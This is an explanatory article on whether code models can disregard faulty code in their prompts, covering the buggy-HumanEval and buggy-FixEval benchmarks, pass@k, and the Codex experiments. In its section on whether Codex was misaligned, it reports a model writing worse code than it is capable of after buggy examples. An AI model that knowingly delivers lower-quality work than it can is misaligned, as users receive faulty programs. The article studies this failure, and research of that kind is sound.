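# Can code models disregard misleading code in their prompts? The evidence from single-operator changes

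## How code models use a task description and existing code

A code model is a language model, a program that predicts text, trained on large amounts of source code. Programmers use code models to finish a half-written function, fill a gap in a file, or write and change whole programs. In most of these uses, the model works from existing code and a specification, which is a written description of what the program must do. The two usually agree, but sometimes the code contradicts the specification. For example, a programmer might ask for a function that adds up a list when the first lines already subtract. Many models have continued such code as if it were correct, and the finished program fails. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how readily a model should depart from the user's code.

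### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a symbol like `+=`. The model uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that everything earlier in the sequence influences the next choice, including the user's prompt and the model's own output so far. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At a low temperature it nearly always takes the most probable token, while at a higher temperature it picks less probable tokens more often, so the same prompt can give different programs on different runs.

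Training uses the same task. The model predicts each token in a real file from the ones before it, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that comes next. The loss is about 0.1 for a token predicted at 0.9 and about 4.6 for one predicted at 0.01. It does not depend on whether the program works, so when a training file contains a bug, the model is trained to predict the buggy token. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes training Codex, OpenAI's early code model, in this way on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-hosting site GitHub.

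### Why the specification has no built-in priority

Python programmers usually describe a function in a docstring, a quoted passage at the top of the function's body. The early experiments put the specification there, followed directly by the first lines of the program, called the prefix. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, write h for the specification, s for the prefix and c for the completion, the code that the model adds. The finished program is t = s :: c, where :: joins the two texts, and the completion succeeds if t satisfies h. A programmer reads h as the requirement and s as an attempt to meet it, but the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens in which h simply comes first.

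A mechanism called attention computes scores between tokens that set how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next prediction. The model learns from its training data how to compute these scores, and no rule makes a word in the docstring count for more than an operator in the code. A model could learn to favor the docstring, but ordinary files probably teach this only weakly. The docstring and body agree in well-kept code, so there is no conflict to learn from, and when they disagree in badly kept code, the docstring may be the part that is wrong. Chen and colleagues suspected that the docstrings in their data were of lower quality because developers spend less time on them.

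*ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. It rotates the embeddings of data, the vectors of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, so that the same word is represented differently in data than in an instruction. Someone still has to label which parts of the prompt are instructions and which are data.

Chat products label the turns of a conversation, but within one message the user's request and pasted code usually arrive as plain text. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) asked 20 models to edit a pasted text or program, with a casual remark typed on the line below it. Every model sometimes included the remark in the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Markers around the paste cut the rate significantly in 19 of the 20 models; for Claude Opus 4.8 it fell from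 19% to 2%. Models included the remark more often when it fitted the material, such as a code comment typed below code, and for the same model the rate rose to 56%. This mistake differs from trusting a wrong operator, since the remark contradicts nothing, but it shows that models infer the boundary between sources from wording and layout, and often infer it wrongly. Even a model that knew exactly where the user's code began and ended would still have to decide whether to believe it.

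### Continuation, infilling and chat

In plain continuation, the prompt ends with the prefix, and the model continues from there. Chen and colleagues gave Codex a function's header and docstring and let it write the body. Their software cut the output as soon as a new line began with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign, because the model would otherwise go on to write more functions. In this format, a model can add text but can't delete any. Under these stop rules, it also couldn't write a second, correct definition of the function below the faulty one.

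In infilling, a model fills a gap in code using the code on both sides. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) showed in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* that a model which only predicts forward can learn this from rearranged files. They cut a document at random into a beginning, a middle and an end, moved the middle after the end, and marked the joins with special tokens. The model therefore sees both sides before it predicts the middle. In their main runs they rearranged half of the documents, and the models continued ordinary text as well as models without infilling training. A later variant, *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025), uses the code's syntax tree to choose the pieces. The early Codex and CodeGen models could only continue from left to right, but according to *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction* (2024),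 most code models since then have had infilling training. Infilling can repair a wrong operator only if the gap covers it, because the model can't change code outside the gap, just as it can't change the existing code in plain continuation.

A chat request describes the desired result in words and includes the existing code for the model to work from. The model returns a whole function, so it can change any line, but it does not always change a wrong one. In *Coding in a Bubble?*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) prompted four models in roughly this way, giving them a requirement, some code to reuse and the program it had to fit into. In their opening example, all four models kept a plus sign that was wrong for that program.

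### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model, which has had only the training described so far, treats an instruction as one more text to continue. To get a repair from it, a user has to write a document in which a repair would naturally come next. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes one such prompt, which imitated a discussion on a code-hosting site. One user posts the buggy function and asks for a fix, the post has 100 upvotes, and a second user replies that the fixed code follows. The paper also reports that most base models do poorly when asked to fix bugs and that instruction-tuned models do better.

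Instruction tuning continues a model's training on examples that pair a request with a good response, including requests to debug code. Developers commonly add a further stage that rewards the responses people prefer. Barolo points out that these rewards also favour agreement with the user. When a user supplies faulty code, this push towards agreement conflicts with the training to debug.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Its developers train it with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical or coding problems. The steps become part of the sequence, so if the model writes that the loop subtracts where the task says to add, that remark can influence the code that follows. A base model that simply continues the prompt cannot write such a remark first, because its next token is already part of the program.

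All of these can come from one base model. The Allen Institute for AI, with university partners, trained a base model at each of two sizes and developed each into an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons first. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger base model scores 65.8% on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and that the later Olmo 3.1 Think model of the same size scores 91.5% on HumanEvalPlus, a version with more tests. Because the test sets differ, the gap between the two scores only roughly measures what the later training adds. The term "base" has also become looser. The Olmo team, for example, deliberately included instructions and reasoning examples in the later stages of base training.

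Model type and prompt format can vary independently. An editor can use an instruction-tuned model for plain continuation, and the StarCoder 2 prompt used continuation to produce something like a chat answer. A result from a small base model doing plain continuation, the usual set-up in 2023, may therefore not hold for a reasoning model that may return the whole function.

### Ignoring, compensating and overriding

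Suppose the specification is "return the sum of the numbers in the list", and the function begins with these two lines:

```python
total = 0
for x in numbers: total -= x
```

The operator should be `+=`. The two lines would then be a reference prefix, which is the opening of a solution known to be correct, and the obvious completion would be `return total`. Changing the operator makes that completion fail. Dinh and colleagues call a small edit to a reference prefix a potential bug if it makes a previously working completion violate the specification. The bug is only potential because the program's correctness still depends on the code that follows. A model can respond in three ways.

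The model can ignore the fault and write `return total` as before. The function then returns −6 for the list [1, 2, 3]. Ignoring the fault cannot produce a correct program, because the original completion no longer works after the edit.

The model can leave the faulty operator in place and compensate with unusual code that makes the whole program correct. Here, `return -total` makes the program return 6, though it looks odd and a reviewer might well object to it.

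The model can instead override the fault by changing, replacing or discarding the faulty code. In a chat answer, it can correct the operator to `+=`. In plain continuation, it can add `return sum(numbers)`, which leaves the loop in the file but doesn't use its result.

Only compensating and overriding can yield a correct program, and an attempt at either may still fail. A model that writes `return abs(total)` has reacted to the minus sign, and the function now works for [1, 2, 3], but it returns 3 instead of −3 for [−1, −2]. Dinh and colleagues use "ignore" more loosely. For example, they apply it to a successful completion that bypasses a faulty branch, which is an override in the terms above.

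### Tests and pass@k

Researchers judge the finished program by running it. Comparing its text with a reference solution works badly, because a correct function can be written in many ways and a wrong one may differ from a right one by a single character. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues introduced with Codex, has 164 handwritten problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a program counts as correct if it passes every test for its problem. A wrong program can still pass if the tests are weak. For example, the version of the summing function that subtracts would pass a suite that used only the lists [] and [5, −5], since both sum to zero. Dinh and colleagues also judged programs by running tests for their buggy-HumanEval benchmark, which reverses one operator in each prefix.

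Since the same prompt can give different programs, one run says little. The usual measure is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Researchers draw n samples for a problem, count the c samples that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k samples from the n contains only failures, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one success.

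If c = 2 of n = 10 samples pass, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, the share of samples that pass. Of the C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three samples, C(8, 3) = 56 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Treating the draws as independent would instead give 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, an estimate that Chen and colleagues show is biased.

The choice of k affects how to interpret a result on faulty prefixes. If a model ignores the fault in 99 of 100 samples and overrides it in one, its pass@1 is 0.01 and its pass@100 is 1. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for a user who receives a single suggestion. When pass@1 is low, the model may have ignored the fault, tried to compensate for it and failed, or been unable to solve the problem even without the fault. Experimenters also run the model on the reference prefix to rule out the last possibility, but someone has to read the completions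 to distinguish the first two.

### Four views and three questions of fact

The imitation view, which Chen and colleagues proposed for Codex, is that a model trained to continue text also continues its quality, so buggy code in the prompt leads the model to write worse code than it can. The non-reaction view, which Dinh and colleagues favour for most of the failures they inspected, is that one changed operator barely shifts the model's predictions, so the model writes the completion that usually follows such code. The format view is that a model that can only add text has to correct a fault by means that are rare in ordinary programs, such as redefining the function, so it seldom does. A fourth view is that a model should usually keep the user's code, because that code is evidence of what the user wants and a model that rewrites it too readily will spoil code that was right.

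These views differ on three factual questions. The first is whether models can detect that the operator is wrong. If a model's own probabilities indicate the error and it still writes the usual completion, it has not failed for lack of information. The second is how newer models behave when the wrong code looks plausible and they can return a whole function. If the format were the main obstacle, most of the failures should disappear. The third is whether training can teach models to rewrite faulty code and still leave correct code alone.

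## The operator-change test and its main result

Most of the controlled evidence on this failure goes back to one experiment. In 2023, Dinh and colleagues gave small code models pairs of prefixes, one the opening of a correct program and the other the same text with a single operator reversed. Because nothing else in the prompt changed, any difference in how often the finished programs worked must come from the operator, apart from sampling noise. With the reversed operator, the models almost never produced a working program, and they did worse than when given no code at all.

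### What makes a prefix faulty

A prefix is an unfinished program, so nobody can run it to check whether it is wrong, and tools that find or repair bugs have little information to work with. Dinh and colleagues therefore define a potential bug using a completion that worked before the prefix was edited. The reference prefix s and a completion c form a program t = s :: c that satisfies the specification h. The small edit turns s into s′, and t′ = s′ :: c no longer satisfies h.

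The definition does not quantify "small", but the edit is one operator in the main benchmark and at most 20 characters in a second one.

Given h and s′, a model should produce a complete program that satisfies h, but the program does not have to begin with s′. Dinh and colleagues dropped that requirement because keeping the faulty lines can make a correct program hard or even impossible to write. In their main test, however, the models simply continued from s′, so the faulty lines stayed in the program.

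### The bank account example

Their running example is a HumanEval problem called `below_zero`. The function receives a list of deposits and withdrawals on an account that starts at zero. It must return True if the balance ever falls below zero, and False otherwise. The faulty prefix, with its loop variable renamed to `amount`, is this:

```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for amount in operations:
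        balance -= amount
        if balance < 0:
```

The correct solution has `+=` in the fourth line and ends like this:

```python
            return True
    return False
```

The input [1, 2] represents two deposits, which bring the account to 1 and then 3, so the function should return False. With `-=`, the variable `balance` is −1 after the first deposit, so the condition `balance < 0` is true and the usual ending returns True. The variable always holds the true balance with its sign reversed, so the function returns True as soon as the account is in credit.

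The mistake is easy to miss with a small, unlucky choice of tests. OpenAI's published version of HumanEval has six tests for this problem, and the faulty program passes four of them. One uses the empty list. In the other three, the account starts in credit and later goes below zero, so the program gives the right answer for the wrong reason. An example in the docstring does expose the fault, because the correct result for [1, 2, 3] is False and the faulty program returns True.

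*Fine-tuning Language Models for Joint Rewriting and Completion of Code* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) prints a completion in which CodeGen-2B, one of the models in the experiment, departed from the usual ending. The model made the given branch return False, then added a condition after it that returns True when the variable is zero or more. The function gives the right answer for [1, 2] but the wrong one for [1, 2, −4, 5], because it returns False at the first deposit and never reaches the withdrawal of 4 that overdraws the account. The model seems to have added the condition to compensate for the minus sign, without accounting for what the variable now meant.

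A correct continuation does exist:

```python
            pass
        if balance > 0:
            return True
    return False
```

In Python, `pass` does nothing, so the given branch has no effect. The new condition is true exactly when the real balance is below zero. For [1, 2], the variable becomes −1 and then −3, and the function returns False. For [1, 2, −4, 5], it becomes −1, −3 and then 1, and the function returns True. The function works on every list, but few programmers would write it this way, and a reader would probably wonder what the empty branch was for.

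The same ending also shows how much "faulty" depends on the reference completion. If this odd program were the reference, `-=` would be the right operator and changing it to `+=` would be the potential bug, since [1, 2] would bring the variable to 1 and the function would return True. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that a reference prefix can be buggy relative to some other reference, but they assume that it is close to how people prefer to write the program and that departures from it are usually less welcome. That assumption seems safe for `below_zero`, because a variable called `balance` should hold the balance.

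### Building buggy-HumanEval

Dinh and colleagues produced such cases automatically from the reference solutions in HumanEval. Their software parsed each solution into its grammatical parts and looked for operators with an opposite, such as the arithmetic operator `+`, the comparison `==` or the assignment `+=`. It replaced one with its opposite and ran the altered program. If every test still passed, they dropped the case. If at least one test failed, they cut the program off at a line after the change.

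The researchers used the altered program's lines above the cut as the faulty prefix. They cut the original solution at the same line, using the part above as the reference prefix and the rest as the reference completion. The altered program is exactly the faulty prefix followed by the reference completion, so its failed test shows that the case meets the definition.

The resulting dataset, buggy-HumanEval, has 1,896 cases from 107 of the 164 HumanEval problems. The selected problems have longer solutions than the rest, averaging 8.2 lines against 2.9, as expected, since a one-line solution cannot be cut partway through. The test therefore leaves out many of the easiest problems, which may partly explain why the models' scores look low even without a fault.

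A problem supplies about 18 cases on average, but the number varies a lot because a longer solution has more operators to change and more places to cut. A plain average over all cases would mostly reflect a few problems with long solutions, so Dinh and colleagues average within each problem first and then across problems. If a model failed all 60 cases from one problem and passed both cases from another, the plain average would be 2/62, or about 3%, while the average by problem would be 50%. Averaging by problem gives each problem equal weight, but cases from the same problem still aren't independent. The evidence comes from 107 problems, so the count of 1,896 cases overstates how varied it is.

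### Where the fault and the cut lie

Dinh and colleagues note in their conference slides that performance can depend on the positions of both the fault and the cut. The `below_zero` example shows why.

If the cut came one line earlier, right after `balance -= amount`, the model would write the condition itself and could produce a correct program with `if balance > 0:`, which differs from the usual line by one character. With the cut after `if balance < 0:`, it has to leave the given branch empty and add another condition. If the cut came one line later, after `return True`, nothing the model added inside the function could correct it, because the function would return True for the list `[1]` before Python reached any of the new code. The model would have to write something outside the function, such as a second definition of `below_zero`, which would replace the first.

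The position of the fault matters for a similar reason. A minus sign after the loop is enough to repair the summing function described earlier, but `below_zero` determines its result inside the loop, so a repair after the loop comes too late.

A model can fail a case on this benchmark because it missed an easy way to compensate for the changed operator, or because no natural continuation would correct the program. A model restricted to plain continuation therefore cannot be expected to score as high as it does with correct prefixes.

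### The pass rates

The experiment covered two families of openly available models, CodeGen from Salesforce and InCoder from Meta. The number in a model's name is its count of parameters, the values that training adjusts, in millions (M) or billions (B). Dinh and colleagues drew 100 completions for each case, or 189,600 programs for one model and one type of prompt.

They compared three prompts. One had the specification and the reference prefix, and one had the specification and the faulty prefix. In the last they removed the code and left the problem description, the function header and the examples. The pass@1 scores on buggy-HumanEval, in %, were:

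| Model | Reference prefix | Faulty prefix | No prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| CodeGen-2B | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| CodeGen-16B | 68.9 | 4.4 | 20.2 |
| InCoder-1B | 41.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| InCoder-6B | 50.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 |

CodeGen-2B's score falls from 54.9 with the reference prefix to 3.1. Dinh and colleagues describe this in their abstract as a drop of more than 50%, meaning percentage points. The relative drop is 94%.

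Part of that fall comes from how the test selects operator changes. It keeps a change only if it breaks the reference completion, so a model that always writes the reference completion will score zero, however capable it is. Another part comes from losing the help of the reference prefix, which contains part of a correct solution and raises CodeGen-2B's score from 9.3 to 54.9.

The comparison with the last column is more surprising. A model given the faulty prefix still has the same description and examples as in the no-prefix prompt, plus several lines of code that are correct except for one operator. If it could ignore those lines and solve the problem from the description, it would score about as well as it does with no prefix. Dinh and colleagues treat that score as the minimum for a well-behaved model, which should take the user's code as a hint and at worst discard it. CodeGen-2B reaches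 a third of that minimum, InCoder-6B about a seventh, and InCoder-1B about an eighth.

The models sometimes write a correct program from the description alone, but they do so less often once they have seen the faulty lines, so inability to solve the problems can't explain the result. The user would have done better to delete the draft and ask again than to ask for a completion.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a model with no prefix writes the whole program, while a model with a faulty prefix has to continue from lines it cannot delete. The faulty lines do harm, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the harm comes from misleading the model and how much from limiting what it can write. Dinh and colleagues also tried three repair methods, which raised the scores but left them far below those for reference prefixes. To look for signs that the models had reacted to the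 changed operator, they placed completions under the other prefix of the pair.

### Mistakes from real submissions

A reversed operator is an artificial mistake, and the mistakes programmers actually make might do less damage. Dinh and colleagues built a second benchmark, buggy-FixEval, to check this. Its source data pairs a rejected programming-contest submission with a later accepted one by the same person for the same problem. The difference between the two shows what the person had to fix.

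They cut both programs in half and used the first halves as the faulty prefix and the reference prefix. To ensure that the difference was a correction and not a rewrite, they kept only pairs whose first halves differed by at most 20 characters, ignoring comments and spaces. They read the remaining pairs and removed those in which the two halves did the same thing or the reference half already solved the problem. Finally, they joined each faulty half to the second half of the accepted program and confirmed that the result failed a test. This left 292 cases. In the no-prefix prompt for this benchmark, they kept the lines that read the input data.

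The pass@1 scores, in %, were:

| Model | Reference prefix | Faulty prefix | No prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 27.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| CodeGen-2B | 37.8 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| InCoder-1B | 24.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| InCoder-6B | 32.3 | 1.8 | 6.4 |

The result does not depend on artificial faults. When the faults are people's real mistakes, every model still scores worst with the faulty prefix and better with no prefix. The damage is somewhat milder than on buggy-HumanEval. CodeGen-2B keeps 11% of its reference score here, compared with 6% there, and CodeGen-350M comes fairly close to its no-prefix score. Real mistakes may be easier to work around than a reversed operator, but this is a guess, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

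### What a larger model gains

One might expect a bigger model to notice the wrong operator more often. The answer depends on what one measures. The figures below follow from the buggy-HumanEval scores:

| Model | Points lost from reference score | Share of reference score kept | Points below no-prefix score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 42.3 | 1.6% | 4.0 |
| CodeGen-2B | 51.8 | 5.6% | 6.2 |
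| CodeGen-16B | 64.5 | 6.4% | 15.8 |
| InCoder-1B | 40.6 | 1.2% | 3.4 |
| InCoder-6B | 49.6 | 2.0% | 5.9 |

In both families, larger models lose more points because they have higher reference scores. All the scores with a faulty prefix are close to zero, so the loss nearly equals the reference score. The larger loss therefore doesn't show that larger models are more easily misled.

The share a model keeps is a fairer measure, and it rises a little with size. Most of the rise in CodeGen comes between 350 million and 2 billion parameters. Increasing the size eightfold, to 16 billion, adds less than one percentage point. The results in the last column are less encouraging. CodeGen-16B is much better than the smaller CodeGen models at solving these problems from the description, but it loses most of that advantage when given a faulty prefix. It then scores 4.4, slightly less than the 4.7 that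 CodeGen-350M gets with no code, even though it has about 46 times as many parameters.

These conclusions depend heavily on the three scores for CodeGen-16B, and another paper reports very different ones. Wang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, used the same 1,896 cases. Their scores for CodeGen-2B match the earlier ones to the decimal. For CodeGen-16B, they report 63.4 with the reference prefix, 17.5 with the faulty prefix and 30.4 with no prefix. By these figures, the model keeps 28% of its reference score, and the loss shrinks from 51.8 points at 2 billion parameters to 45.9 at 16 billion.

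Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The sampling settings or the model version may have differed. They also tested StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters and scored 18.2 with the faulty prefix and 35.4 without one. That is close to their result for CodeGen-16B, but something in their set-up may have raised both scores. It therefore remains unclear how much growing from 2 to 16 billion parameters helped. In both papers, the larger model still scored higher without the faulty code.

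### Limits of the test

Every change in buggy-HumanEval replaces an operator with its opposite. This is a narrow class of mistakes, and perhaps an unusually harmful one, since a reversed sign can reverse every answer. Wang and colleagues tested a wider range. They changed operators into others of the same type, added logical operators such as `and` and `or`, and introduced six further kinds of edit, including wrong variable names, altered numbers and missing `break` statements. They applied these edits to 100 problems from MBPP, another collection of short Python tasks.

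Without any repair or extra training, CodeGen-2B scored 4.9 with a faulty prefix and 6.7 with no prefix, while StarCoder scored 14.2 and 40.5 respectively. On a companion set with two faults in each prefix, StarCoder scored 13.8, so a single fault seems to cause most of the harm.

These two papers don't show that the result extends beyond Python or beyond short, self-contained problems. In a real project, the model may also see other functions that call the unfinished one, the project's tests and the programmer's recent edits. Any of these could help it recognise a wrong operator, or give it more wrong code to follow. The benchmark also adds the faults itself, so its scores can't be used to predict how often completion will fail in daily work. That depends on how often unfinished code contains such faults.

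The most serious limit is the age of the models. All five are base models from before 2023, and the problems they struggled with have since become easy. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists a system built on GPT-4o that solves 94.5% of HumanEval from the description. A faulty prefix could lower the score of a model at that level by much more, but such a model is also far better able to detect the fault. HumanEval's solutions have been public since 2021, so a recent model given the same test might correct the operator in `below_zero` only because it has memorized the program.

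Better evidence on newer models comes from tests on other code. For example, *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports tests of GPT-4 and GPT-4o on real bug-prone code, and Zhang and colleagues saw four models keep a wrong plus sign in adapted code.

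## The view that models imitate the quality of the code they are given

Small models scored badly on the operator-change tests after faulty code. The oldest explanation is the imitation view, which Chen and colleagues proposed for Codex in 2021.

### Why prediction should carry faults forward

Some programmers make many more mistakes than others, so bugs probably cluster in certain files. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful programmers wrote half of all files and get 5% of their functions wrong, while careless programmers wrote the other half and get 30% wrong. With no earlier functions to go by, the chance that a function is wrong is 17.5%. That chance falls to 12% if the file opens with three correct functions, because its author is then more likely to be careful, and rises to 30% if it opens with three faulty ones, because the author is then almost certainly careless.

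A model lowers its average loss by matching such frequencies. Training therefore rewards it for picking up signs of a careless author, and never for writing better code than that author would have. A larger model usually predicts more accurately, so it should distinguish the two kinds of file more sharply. The argument holds even if the model can write the correct function.

There is good evidence that a model's output reflects the quality of its training data. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) describes training three models further on Python functions and then counting the "code smells" (signs of poor design that make code hard to maintain) in their output. Training on the original functions increased the number of smells, and training on cleaned-up versions reduced it significantly. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* reports that models also reproduce specific bugs. Seven models continued real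 Java files from just before a line that had once contained a bug. GPT-4 got 12.27% of these lines right, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, rising to 82.61% for GPT-4o. The experimenters had planted nothing in the code above the line, so the models had probably learned these bugs in training.

The imitation view also requires that faults in the prompt lower the quality of the output. Even if they do, the model may only be repeating a specific fault. Suppose an earlier function stops a loop one step too soon. If the model writes the same loop in a new function, it may simply have copied the pattern. If it writes the loop correctly but fails to handle an empty list, the earlier bug seems to have lowered the general standard of its code. A model could learn both habits from its training data, but only the second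 is clear evidence that models imitate quality.

### The Codex experiment

Chen and colleagues took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each. They chose bugs that are common in ordinary code, such as a loop that is off by one step or a single mistyped character. Programs with these bugs often run without an error but give a wrong answer.

They then tested Codex models of several sizes on 158 HumanEval problems. Some prompts had no worked examples. The others had three above the problem, each with a docstring and a solution, drawn at random from the 30 but excluding the problem itself. The three solutions were either all correct or all buggy. Some prompts also had a comment just before the task telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

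Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The instruction helped a little but did not close the gap. With no examples, Codex still did significantly worse than it was capable of, so the gap may include some help from the correct examples as well as harm from the buggy ones.

The bugs in the prompt were in finished solutions to other problems, and the model wrote the whole body of the new function. Chen and colleagues did not test prompts containing a faulty draft of that function, although their warning about the danger to a user with "subtle mistakes in their code" seems to describe that case.

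This makes the experiment almost the reverse of the operator-change test, in which a model that ignores the reversed operator will fail because the operator stays in the program. Here, a model that ignored the bugs in the worked examples would score as well as it does after correct ones. The lower score therefore means that the buggy examples changed what Codex wrote. The output format can't explain the drop, since Codex was free to write a correct function from its first line.

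The set-up also differs from a user's draft in a way that may exaggerate the effect. Few-shot prompting, which places worked examples before a task, is a standard way to show a model what kind of answer to give. Three wrong solutions in a row may therefore show the model that the user wants wrong solutions, while one reversed operator in an otherwise sound function is a much weaker signal.

The examples solved other problems, so Codex could rarely have produced a plausible answer by copying a whole example. This favours the view that it imitated their quality. But Chen and colleagues report how often the programs failed, not which mistakes they contained, so Codex may have copied individual mistakes, such as stopping a loop too soon.

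### Whether Codex was misaligned

Chen and colleagues called this result misalignment, which they describe informally as a model being "capable" of doing what we want but "choosing" not to. They tried to replace those words with conditions an experimenter can check. A model is capable of a task if some technique, such as a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data, can bring out the ability without adding it. It is misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it is capable both of outputting A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

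The evidence for the first ability is good. The same model wrote correct programs more often when given correct examples, and those examples solved other problems, so they can't have supplied many of the answers. But this result is an average over all problems, so it doesn't show which individual failures Codex could have avoided.

Research on the internal workings of models supports the same conclusion. A language model computes its prediction in a series of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional answer partway through. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models worked examples with either correct or incorrect answers. The models behaved similarly in the early layers, but after a certain layer their behavior diverged, and accuracy with the incorrect examples fell progressively. Halawi and colleagues identified components in the late layers that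 copied false information from the examples, and disabling these components reduced the decline. The models' intermediate answers could therefore be more accurate than their final output. However, the mechanism the study found is copying, and it did not test code.

There is much less evidence for the second ability. Chen and colleagues assume that a little further training would teach the model to detect the instruction to write correct code. They didn't test this, and almost any model would pass such a test, because it only has to recognise one sentence. Recognising a bug in a solution is a different ability, and it matters more when the user doesn't know about the bug.

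The instruction's small effect has several possible explanations. Codex may have identified the comment as a request and continued the pattern anyway. It may also, like other base models, have treated the comment as one more line of text. The comment could even have made buggy code more likely, because a file that mentions bugs in its earlier code is likely to contain bugs. Chen and colleagues concede in a footnote that their definition has "various problems and subtleties".

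Chen and colleagues also consider whether the buggy prompts might have confused Codex, since models often do worse on input unlike their training data. They think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose common kinds of bug. The prompts with correct examples further support their view, since they had the same unusual layout of several short exercises in a row. However, a run of solutions that each contradict their own docstring is still unfamiliar. The experiment did not include a set of odd but correct solutions, which would have shown whether unfamiliarity alone lowers the score.

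### What the growing gap means

Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist, and perhaps get worse, with more data, larger models and longer training. The growing gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected tasks on which language models do worse as they become better at prediction. They classed the Codex result as "unwanted imitation", their term for imitating undesirable patterns in the training data. They also noted that the larger Codex models wrote correct code more often after buggy examples than the smaller ones did, but that their scores relative to prompts without bugs were worse.

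As with the CodeGen scores, the gap may have grown only because larger models start from a higher score. Chen and colleagues discuss only the gap. To show that larger models imitate bugs more strongly, they would also have needed to show that larger models lose a larger share of their score.

McKenzie and colleagues ran no code experiment of their own, so their label interprets the Codex result without adding evidence for it. Their main example of unwanted imitation is a logic task that uses valid arguments of a kind people often misjudge, such as: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; therefore he has no pet. In most model families, the small models accepted these arguments and the large ones rejected them, as if the large ones had learned the human mistake. However, the right answer was always "yes", so the small models may have succeeded only because they tended to say yes. The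 later, more capable GPT-4 was also nearly perfect. Because the trend reversed, it is a poor basis for predicting that larger code models will imitate bugs more, and McKenzie and colleagues say that the future of unwanted imitation is hard to predict.

### Copied lines

Telling copying apart from low quality requires looking at what the models wrote. Jones and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, with two experiments on a later Codex model and the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen. They based the experiments on findings from psychology that irrelevant wording and arbitrary starting values can sway people's judgements.

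In the first experiment, named after the framing effect, they placed an irrelevant function above each HumanEval problem. It had the header and docstring of another problem, chosen at random, and its body was a single planted line. Without the extra function, Codex solved 32.9% of the problems. With it, the results in % were:

| Planted line | Correct programs | Programs with the planted line | Correct programs expected from copying alone |
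|---|---|---|---|
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 2.4 | 91.7 | 2.7 |
| `pass` | 3.0 | 92.7 | 2.4 |
| `assert False` | 3.3 | 92.7 | 2.4 |
| `return False` | 4.9 | 65.6 | 11.3 |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 10.6 | 62.2 | 12.4 |

Accuracy fell by 22.3 to 30.5 points. On average, Codex wrote the planted line 81% of the time, compared with 4.5% with the ordinary prompts. CodeGen wrote it 70.7% of the time, and never with the ordinary prompts. Both models wrote `return False` even in functions whose header required a different return type.

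The last column of the table estimates what Codex would score if every program with the planted line failed and the rest succeeded at the usual rate of 32.9%. For `pass`, 7.3% of the programs did not have the line, so the estimate is 32.9% of 7.3%, or 2.4%. In four of the five rows, the estimate is within two percentage points of the score that Jones and Steinhardt measured. Copying one line is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the drop in score in those rows, and there is little sign that the rest of Codex's code got worse. With `return False`, Codex did worse than copying alone would explain, so something else must have gone wrong too. The estimates are rough because the problems on which Codex did not copy the line may have been easier or harder than average.

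Prediction can also explain this copying. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that functions on GitHub may tend to contain `pass` when the function before them does. This is plausible because programmers often leave several functions empty to fill in later. But an empty function is a placeholder rather than a poor attempt at a solution, so the result doesn't show that Codex imitates bad programming.

The second experiment, named after anchoring, used a flawed attempt at the same problem. Above the problem, Jones and Steinhardt placed a function with the same header, the first lines of a correct solution, and two planted lines that looped over the inputs and printed them. Below it came the real problem, usually with the same correct first lines for the model to continue. One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common. The function that Codex completed was essentially this:

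```python
def common(l1, l2):
    ret = set()
    for e1 in l1:
        for var in [l1, l2]:
            if e1 in var:
                ret.add(e1)
    return sorted(ret)
```

The fourth line is the planted loop, and the condition below it resembles the correct solution. Every element of `l1` is in `l1`, so the function returns all the distinct elements of the first list. For [1, 2] and [2, 3], it returns [1, 2] instead of [2].

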